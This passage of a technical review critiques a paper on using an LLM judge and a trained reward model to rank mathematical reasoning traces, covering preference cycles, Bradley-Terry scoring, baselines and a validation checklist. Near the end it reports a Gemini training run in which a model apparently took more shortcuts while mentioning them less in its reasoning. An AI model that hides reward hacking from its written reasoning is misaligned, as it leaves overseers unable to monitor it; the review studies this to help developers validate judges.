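| Macro-effectiveness | A, B, C | A | B | A |
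| Micro-effectiveness | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Macro-efficiency | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 2–1 | B, 2–1 | C, 2–1 |

Taking a majority vote across dimensions can produce a cycle in which trace A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even though each dimension ranks the three traces consistently. Voting theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

Giving effectiveness double weight or putting it first doesn't remove the cycle. A and B each win one effectiveness dimension, so efficiency decides in favour of A. C beats A in the same way, and B beats C on both effectiveness dimensions. Requiring unanimity avoids the cycle because none of the three pairs then has a winner.

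The fifth prompt can also make the judge's overall preferences circular if the judge gives the most weight to efficiency in one pair and to effectiveness in another, even when it has a good reason each time.

Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter when a developer wants to choose the best of sixteen traces, since the winner of a knockout tournament may depend on how the traces are paired. They also matter for training a reward model, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. Zhang and colleagues capped the number of pairs per problem, so their data could hardly reveal any cycles. If they drew four pairs at random from 28 correct traces, the chance that any three traces were all compared with one another is about 0.15%.

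### Measured cycles

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves in this way. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, and had a judge compare three models' responses in all three pairings. They showed the judge each pair twice in each order and averaged its preferences.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive (they fitted no consistent ranking) on 4.0% of the instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength and on 8.4% when all three were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was between 21% and 23% however close the models were. Both judges are old, and they compared ordinary responses rather than reasoning traces. The difference between close and distant models is probably the finding that carries over best. Traces that all reach the correct answer are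 often close in quality, so non-transitive preferences should be more common among them than among a mix of good and bad responses.

Position bias was involved in almost all of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive preferences. Xu and colleagues' counts imply 180 such cases across four groups of three models, and in 178 of them the judge's preference in at least one pair changed with the order of the responses. Preferences were non-transitive for 8.5% of the instructions where order changed a preference and 0.2% of those where it made no difference. Xu and colleagues also blame the judge's reasoning, which may apply different criteria to different pairs. The two remaining cases are weak evidence for that, but the counts don't rule it out, because responses of similar quality could cause both position bias and shifting criteria.

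This is encouraging for Zhang and colleagues' procedure, which keeps only verdicts that survive a change of order. But other parts of the procedure may make preferences less transitive. In Xu and colleagues' tests, having the judge reason before its verdict reduced position bias but led to more non-transitive preferences, while allowing ties increased both. Some contradictions that involve ties may be harmless, since a judge might reasonably see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C.

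### Round robins and Bradley–Terry scores

The usual remedy is to compare every trace with every other and then find the scores that fit all the results best. The Bradley–Terry model gives each trace a score s and assumes that

P(a beats b) = eˢ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eˢ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eˢ⁽ᵇ⁾) = σ(s(a) − s(b)).

A trace's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each trace a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring trace a 73% chance. To fit the scores, a program minimises the sum of −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) over all comparisons. Zhang and colleagues train their reward model with the same formula, but a neural network produces each score from the text of the trace.

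For the cycle above, the three differences s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) always add up to zero, so raising one lowers the sum of the other two. The best fit makes all three zero, which gives the traces equal scores and a predicted 50% chance for every pair. That is a fair summary, since each trace won once and lost once, but it hides their quite different strengths.

Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models with a full round robin and Bradley–Terry scores. When they instead compared each model with one fixed baseline, as is common, only 20% of the models kept the same position whichever model served as the baseline. The round robin raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 81.4% to 85.4%. With both methods corrected for response length, the gain was smaller, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

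A round robin of sixteen traces has 120 pairs, so running five prompts per pair in both orders takes 1,200 calls for a single problem. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of matches by comparing each new model mainly with those that have similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. Adding one model to a list of M then takes about log₂M matches instead of M, or four instead of sixteen when M is 16, and the rankings were nearly as good. The same approach should work for choosing among traces, though the judge is also least reliable on close matches.

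### Filtering out contradictory comparisons

Huang and colleagues removed the most contradictory results before fitting the scores. They compared 20 models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, using the original wording and four paraphrases of each question. They counted the cycles of three and four models among each version's 190 comparisons, ignoring cycles made up only of ties. In each subject category, they kept the 25 of 50 versions with the fewest cycles and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to samples of 20 of these.

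They measured the distance between each resulting ranking and one from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. With GPT-5 as the judge, filtering lowered the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056. With Prometheus, an open model built for judging, the average fell from 0.083 to 0.070. For GPT-5, filtering improved the ranking in five of eight categories, including writing and data extraction, but made it worse in the humanities, where the distance rose from 0.044 to 0.061.

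Filtering works best when the cycles come from noise. In the example with three traces, every dimension verdict is right, and the cycle arises only from combining them. Removing those comparisons would discard correct judgements about traces that involve a trade-off. A better approach is to score each trace on each dimension, for example by counting its wins, and then add up the scores. A ranking by total score can't contain a cycle. In the example, each trace has three wins in total, so all three tie, and the separate scores still show what each trace does well.

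## Checking that the preference tracks reasoning quality

A judge can be consistent, unaffected by the order of the traces and free of cycles, and still prefer traces for a poor reason, such as brevity. Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that their labels reflect reasoning quality. People and other models mostly agree with the labels, a reward model trained on them picks better answers, and models trained with that reward score higher on benchmarks.

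### Agreement with people and other models

Zhang and colleagues sampled 400 labelled pairs and had three human experts and three models from other companies mark each one as a win, a tie or a loss. They report how often these verdicts matched the labels, leaving out ties.

| Annotator | Non-tie accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% |
| Human experts | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% |

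Guessing would score 50%, so the labels aren't just a quirk of DeepSeek-V3.2. Large models may share some preferences, such as for tidy notation, so the human figure is the most informative of the four.

With 400 pairs and 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 3 points either way. Excluding ties widens the margin, to 3.4 points if 300 pairs remain. These margins are too wide to show whether the people or Claude Opus 4.6 are more accurate.

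The tie rates are missing, so we don't know how many pairs were dropped. If an expert called 40% of the pairs ties, 90% accuracy on the rest would mean the expert confirmed only 54% of all labels.

It is also unclear whether 90% is the three experts' average accuracy or the accuracy of their majority verdict. If it is the latter and their errors were independent, each expert matched only about 80% of the labels. Knowing how often the experts agreed with each other would help to settle this, and would show how much agreement to expect from a judge.

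The experts apparently judged only the overall preference, so the check can't show whether the four dimension verdicts are right. All 400 pairs also had stable labels, so the check doesn't cover the roughly 25,000 discarded comparisons, which were probably the hardest.

### A reward model that imitates the judge

Zhang and colleagues then trained their thinking reward model (TRM), which gives a single trace a score. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, and trained it on 103,000 pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. On the 1,497 validation pairs, they counted how often each method scored the labelled winner higher:

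| Method | Correct pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 1,326 | 88.6% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7B | 935 | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 693 | 46.3% |

The other two are process reward models that were not trained on these labels. Zhang and colleagues say they expected the TRM to win. The result shows that a fairly small model can learn the judge's preferences well enough to replace about twenty prompts per pair with one quick score per trace. It would learn the judge's biases just as readily, so 88.6% measures how well it imitates the judge.

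The paper describes the Qwen model as close to random, but 46.3% is almost three standard errors below 50%. The model seems to slightly prefer the traces that the judge rejected. This may be because it rewards correct steps whether or not the solution needs them, though that is a guess.

More useful comparisons would take little work. The simplest is with a rule that always picks the shorter trace. If that rule matched 55% of the labels, the TRM would have learned much more than length, but if it matched 80%, most of the TRM's accuracy could come from length alone. Another is with a reward model of the same size trained on labels from one plain prompt, without step graphs or dimensions. Without this second comparison, the TRM's accuracy can't show whether the elaborate procedure produces better labels than a simple one.

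The split between training and validation data also matters, because a problem can supply up to four pairs and one trace can appear in several of them. If some of these pairs were used for training and others for validation, the TRM could pick the winner of a validation pair by recognising a trace that had won in training. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all pairs from the same problem on one side of the split.

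### Picking the best of sixteen

In best-of-N selection, a model attempts a problem N times and a scorer picks one attempt. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, repeating each test five times. Qwen3-8B solved 44.7% of the 2024 problems with one attempt, and 64.0% when the TRM picked one of sixteen attempts.

This gain of 19.3 points is the largest reported. Stronger models gained less on the 2025 problems. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 80.0% to 86.7%, and Qwen3-235B from 71.3% to 78.7%.

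The TRM's lead over the process reward models was small for these two generators. The better process reward model reached 84.7% with GPT-OSS-120B and 76.7% with Qwen3-235B. The exam has 30 problems a year, so five repeats give 150 selected answers, and a two-point lead is three answers. However, the TRM had a harder task, because it was given only the trace, while the process reward models were also given the final response.

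The TRM was trained only on traces with correct answers, so it is surprising that it helps at all here, where the task is to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better outcomes, which may be true, but their test can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation.

### Could brevity explain the gain?

CoTJudger compares the lengths of traces with correct and wrong answers across 21 models. Traces with wrong answers had a higher median token count and a wider spread, including a dense group between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens. Li and colleagues think models write more as they try to recover from a mistake.

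A scorer that only prefers short traces, without reading the reasoning, would therefore often choose a correct one. Suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts, and a correct trace is shorter than a wrong one 70% of the time. With two attempts, both are correct in 25% of cases, and exactly one is correct in 50%. Picking the shorter attempt gives a correct answer in 25% + 0.7 × 50% = 60% of cases, ten percentage points better than picking at random. With sixteen attempts, the shortest would be correct nearly 80% of the time if the lengths of correct and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width.

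The 70% figure is invented, and the real one may be lower. Li and colleagues pooled many problems, and hard problems produce both longer traces and more wrong answers. In best-of-N selection, all sixteen attempts are at the same problem, so only the link between length and error within a problem matters. That link could be much weaker than the pooled one.

Length limits could strengthen it again. Zhang and colleagues don't give the limit for the best-of-N test, but if it was close to the 8,192 tokens they allowed for the dataset, some long attempts would have ended without an answer, and avoiding them would have raised accuracy.

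The paper reports no baseline that picks the shortest complete trace. If that rule brought Qwen3-8B to 62%, the TRM would add almost nothing beyond a preference for short traces, whereas a result of 48% would rule out brevity as the main explanation. Letting the TRM choose only between attempts of nearly equal length would also test this. A preference for efficient traces isn't a flaw in itself, since two of the four dimensions concern efficiency, but a developer who wants only short traces can select them by length without a judge.

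Majority voting, which picks the most common answer among the attempts, is also missing, and it can be hard to beat. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) compared it with two ways of scoring a trace from the model's own token probabilities. With two to eight attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, majority voting averaged 25.9%, while the two scoring methods averaged 25.4% and 25.7%.

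Even if the TRM clearly beat both baselines on best-of-N accuracy, that would only show that it can predict correctness. The preference is supposed to rank traces that all reach the right answer, and best-of-N accuracy scores them all the same.

### Adding the score to a training reward

Zhang and colleagues also used the TRM in reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = r_v · (1 − α + α · sigmoid(r_t)).

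Here r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r_t is the TRM's score, and the sigmoid maps that score to between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a wrong answer receives a reward of 0 and a correct one receives between 0.8 and 1, depending on its trace.

They trained three models for 300 steps and tested them on ten benchmarks, five in science and general reasoning and five in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The middle column uses ReasonFlux-PRM's score in place of the TRM's.

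| Model and subject | Answers only | With ReasonFlux-PRM | With TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | 17.3 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 32.5 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.9 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 44.0 | 44.5 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 27.9 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

The TRM's lead over answers alone is 2.0 to 3.9 points, for about 11% more computing time on the 7-billion-parameter model. This lead is the best evidence that the score is useful, because the TRM improved all six averages and most of the benchmarks have checkable answers. Results on individual benchmarks are noisier. More than a third of Llama's 3.9-point gain in science comes from GPQA-Diamond, where its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, a difference of 14 out of 198 questions.

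The gains don't show that reasoning quality caused them. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO with eight attempts at each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an attempt more or less likely. Gwak and Ritter point out, for a similar reward of their own, that this division can give a small bonus a large effect.

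Take two correct traces whose scores become 0.9 and 0.5 after the sigmoid. With α = 0.2, they earn 0.98 and 0.90.

| Group of eight attempts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, answers only | eight of 1 | 0 for all |
| All correct, with TRM | four of 0.98, four of 0.90 | +1 and −1 |
| Half correct, answers only | four of 1, four of 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Half correct, with TRM | two of 0.98, two of 0.90, four of 0 | +1.08, +0.91 and −1.00 |

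When every attempt at a problem is correct, a reward based only on answers provides no training signal, so any signal comes from the TRM. Adding the TRM gives correct traces with weaker reasoning an advantage of −1, the same as wrong answers get in the third row. The size of α doesn't affect this value, because α cancels when the method divides by the standard deviation. The actual updates also depend on other parts of the algorithm.

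Some of the benefit might therefore come from having any signal at all on those problems. Gwak and Ritter found a case of this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own majority answers. Adding a bonus based on properties of the trace raised the model's accuracy at detecting wrong solutions by 1.24 points, and a bonus of random numbers raised it by the same amount.

They suggest a stricter control that Zhang and colleagues could also apply, which is to compute the real scores and then shuffle them among the correct traces for the same problem. The model receives the same set of rewards, but they are no longer related to each trace's quality. If training with shuffled scores gave half the gain, only the other half could be due to the TRM's preferences. A bonus for brevity would be a second useful control.

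Giving the TRM more weight didn't help. With α = 0.8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 28.1% in science and 43.8% in mathematics, about the same as with answers alone. Unless the drop is noise, it must come from the mixed groups, because α cancels in groups where every attempt is correct. In the half-correct group above, the two kinds of correct trace would have advantages of +1.36 and +0.55, so training would reinforce a correct answer with an average trace much less.

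### The same judge at both ends

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training had improved the reasoning itself by having DeepSeek-V3.2 compare the models' traces, using the same procedure that had produced the labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 preferred traces from the TRM-trained models to those from untrained models, models trained on answers alone and models trained with ReasonFlux-PRM.

That was almost bound to happen, because the TRM imitates DeepSeek-V3.2 and the models were trained to score well on the TRM. Any bias in the judge would have carried over to them. The TRM's own scores rose steadily during training, but they are even weaker evidence because training maximised them.

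GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had already judged the 400 labelled pairs, so having them compare the trained models too would have taken little extra work. A few hundred human comparisons would have been even better.

### Does the reward leave the best policies unchanged?

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that adding a reward for good reasoning to the reward for correct answers can't lead a model to give up accuracy. They say the combined reward has the same optimal policies as the reward for correct answers alone, where a policy is the model's way of choosing what to write.

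The two traces that earn 0.98 and 0.90 are a counterexample to this. A model that always writes the first trace and one that always writes the second are both optimal if only answers count, but the second is not optimal under the combined reward.

Zhang and colleagues' proof relies on a well-known result about reward shaping. A designer can give every state a potential Φ and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step, where γ is a discount factor. Over a trace of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). The best policies stay the same if this total is the same for every trace, which is why designers normally set the potential of all final states to zero. Zhang and colleagues set the final potential to the quality bonus, which differs from trace to trace.

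No wrong answer can earn more than a correct one, so a model that could choose any response to any problem would still always answer correctly. But real models face trade-offs. Suppose one version of a model is right 90% of the time and earns 0.90 for each correct answer, while another is right 85% of the time but earns 0.98. Their average rewards are 0.81 and 0.83, so training would favour the less accurate version. This could happen if a model learned to skip checks that lowered its quality score but occasionally caught an error.

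With α = 0.2, training could lower accuracy in this way by at most a fifth, and the measured results improved. With α = 0.8, it could lower accuracy by up to four fifths. This difference is a better argument for a small α than the proof is.

A second theorem has a similar problem. Under this theorem, one small training update raises the model's expected reward for correct answers by at least the sum of a term that grows with the variance of the TRM's scores and a term for how well those scores align with correctness. If a model already answers every problem correctly, the alignment term is zero, but the variance is positive whenever its traces differ in quality, so the theorem implies an improvement when none is possible.

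### Traces that read well and traces that teach well

If judged quality and training value always went together, the gains in training would at least be indirect evidence for the labels. Gwak and Ritter tested this on traces with correct answers only, using two scores that require no judge:

- **Self-certainty** measures how confident the model was about each token, averaged over the trace.
- **The UID score** measures how the model's uncertainty changes. It is high if uncertainty varies a lot over the whole trace but changes smoothly from one stretch to the next.

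For each problem, they took the correct trace with the highest score and a random correct trace. GPT-6 Luna then rated each trace separately, without knowing how it was chosen, and gave it 1 to 5 points each for validity, sufficiency, consistency and relevance. The trace with the higher total won.

In separate experiments, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on correct solutions to older competition problems. One method was fine-tuning that gave more weight to high-scoring traces. The other trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring trace for each problem over the lowest-scoring one. The controls used equal weights for the first method and random pairs for the second.

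| Score | Judged wins minus losses against random traces | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 27.6% | 27.8% |
| Self-certainty | +13.2 points | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| UID score | −7.7 points | 29.5% | 29.0% |

The judge rated traces selected by self-certainty highest and those selected by the UID score below random ones, but the UID traces produced the better model both times. The UID traces tended to do better only on relevance, which covers repetition and detours. Perhaps a small model learns more from a trace without clutter than from one with a more careful argument.

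This evidence is only suggestive. Only the UID score's 1.9-point gain over equal weights in fine-tuning has a confidence interval that excludes zero (0.4 to 3.4 points). Gwak and Ritter note that they judged and trained on different sets of traces, so they can't say that any particular low-rated trace was good to train on. They also used a single judge, and more than half of its comparisons were ties.

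There is reason to validate a judge separately for comparing models and for producing training data. A developer who wants to know which model reasons better should compare the judge's preferences with those of careful readers. One who wants training data should test whether training on the judge's preferences helps, though a gain wouldn't prove that the judge recognises good reasoning.

### When a trace doesn't show what produced the answer

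A trace can be valid, concise and well organised even if the model remembered the answer, as it probably did in the whooping-cough example. Careful readers could all agree that such a trace is good, so a judge's agreement with people can't show whether the model remembered the answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measurements that can. For causal importance, they cut a trace off after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p of the answer that it gave after the full trace. If the trace has T tokens,

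causal importance = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where pₖ is the probability after k tokens, p_T is the probability after the full trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two probabilities. If the model is 90% sure of its answer from the start, every term is zero. If it is 10% sure during the first half of the trace and 90% sure after that, the result is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

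The other measurement, sufficiency, is whether someone else could follow the trace. They delete every appearance of the answer from the trace and have a second model work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without. If both attempts give the same answer, the trace counts as sufficient. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On a matrix manipulation task, for example, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans. For puzzles where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well, so the traces added little. These were small models on artificial tasks, and larger models probably depend more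 on their traces for hard mathematics.

A reward for well-written traces doesn't address this, and might make it worse. The TRM scores only the written trace, so a model can raise its score by reasoning better or by writing a neater account of the same reasoning. The efficiency prompts used to produce the labels penalise hedging and loosely managed detours. A model trained on those preferences could learn to leave uncertainty and failed attempts out of its traces without reducing either.

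Google came across a related effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run that didn't feed into any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

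| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms in the reasoning that refer to shortcuts | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the traces would have thought the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more. If the last two rows describe the same solutions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

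The TRM rewards clear mathematics instead of punishing admissions as that penalty does, and nobody has reported whether the two have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues could find out by measuring causal importance before and after training. Yu and colleagues also found a possible remedy, which is to add their two measures to the reward for correct answers. This improved both measures without lowering accuracy.

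The risk comes from training on the judge's preference. Using a judge to compare two finished models or to pick one of sixteen attempts doesn't change how a model writes. A developer who needs the traces for monitoring should think hard before training on the preference.

### A checklist for validating a judge

A developer can run these checks on a judge of reasoning traces, starting with the ones that take the least work. The last four apply only if the developer will use the preferences to train a reward model or another model.

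1. **Try trivial rules.** Count how often the labels favour the shorter trace, the one with fewer headings, or the one from a particular model family. A rule that matches most labels needs an explanation.
2. **Plant faults.** Compare sound traces with altered copies, as in the tests described earlier, and check that only the right dimension verdicts change.
3. **Ask people.** Have at least two careful readers judge the same few hundred pairs, each on their own. Draw the pairs before any filtering, and include ties and separate verdicts for each dimension.
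4. **Publish the whole table.** Show how often the judge and the readers each chose the first trace, the second or a tie, together with the readers' agreement with one another and the margin of error.
5. **Use a second judge.** Pick one from a different company and read the pairs on which the two disagree.
6. **Give best-of-N some competition.** Compare the judge's choice with a random attempt, the majority answer and the shortest complete trace, and report how often at least one attempt was correct.
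7. **Split by problem.** Keep all traces for a problem either in the training data or in the test data.
8. **Shuffle the scores.** Repeat the training with the scores exchanged among correct traces for the same problem, and again with a simple bonus for brevity. Run each version more than once.
9. **Change the examiner.** Let people and models that had no part in the labels compare the reasoning before and after training.
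10. **Test whether the model uses its reasoning.** Measure causal importance and sufficiency before and after training, and look for shortcuts in the solutions themselves as well as in what the model writes about them.
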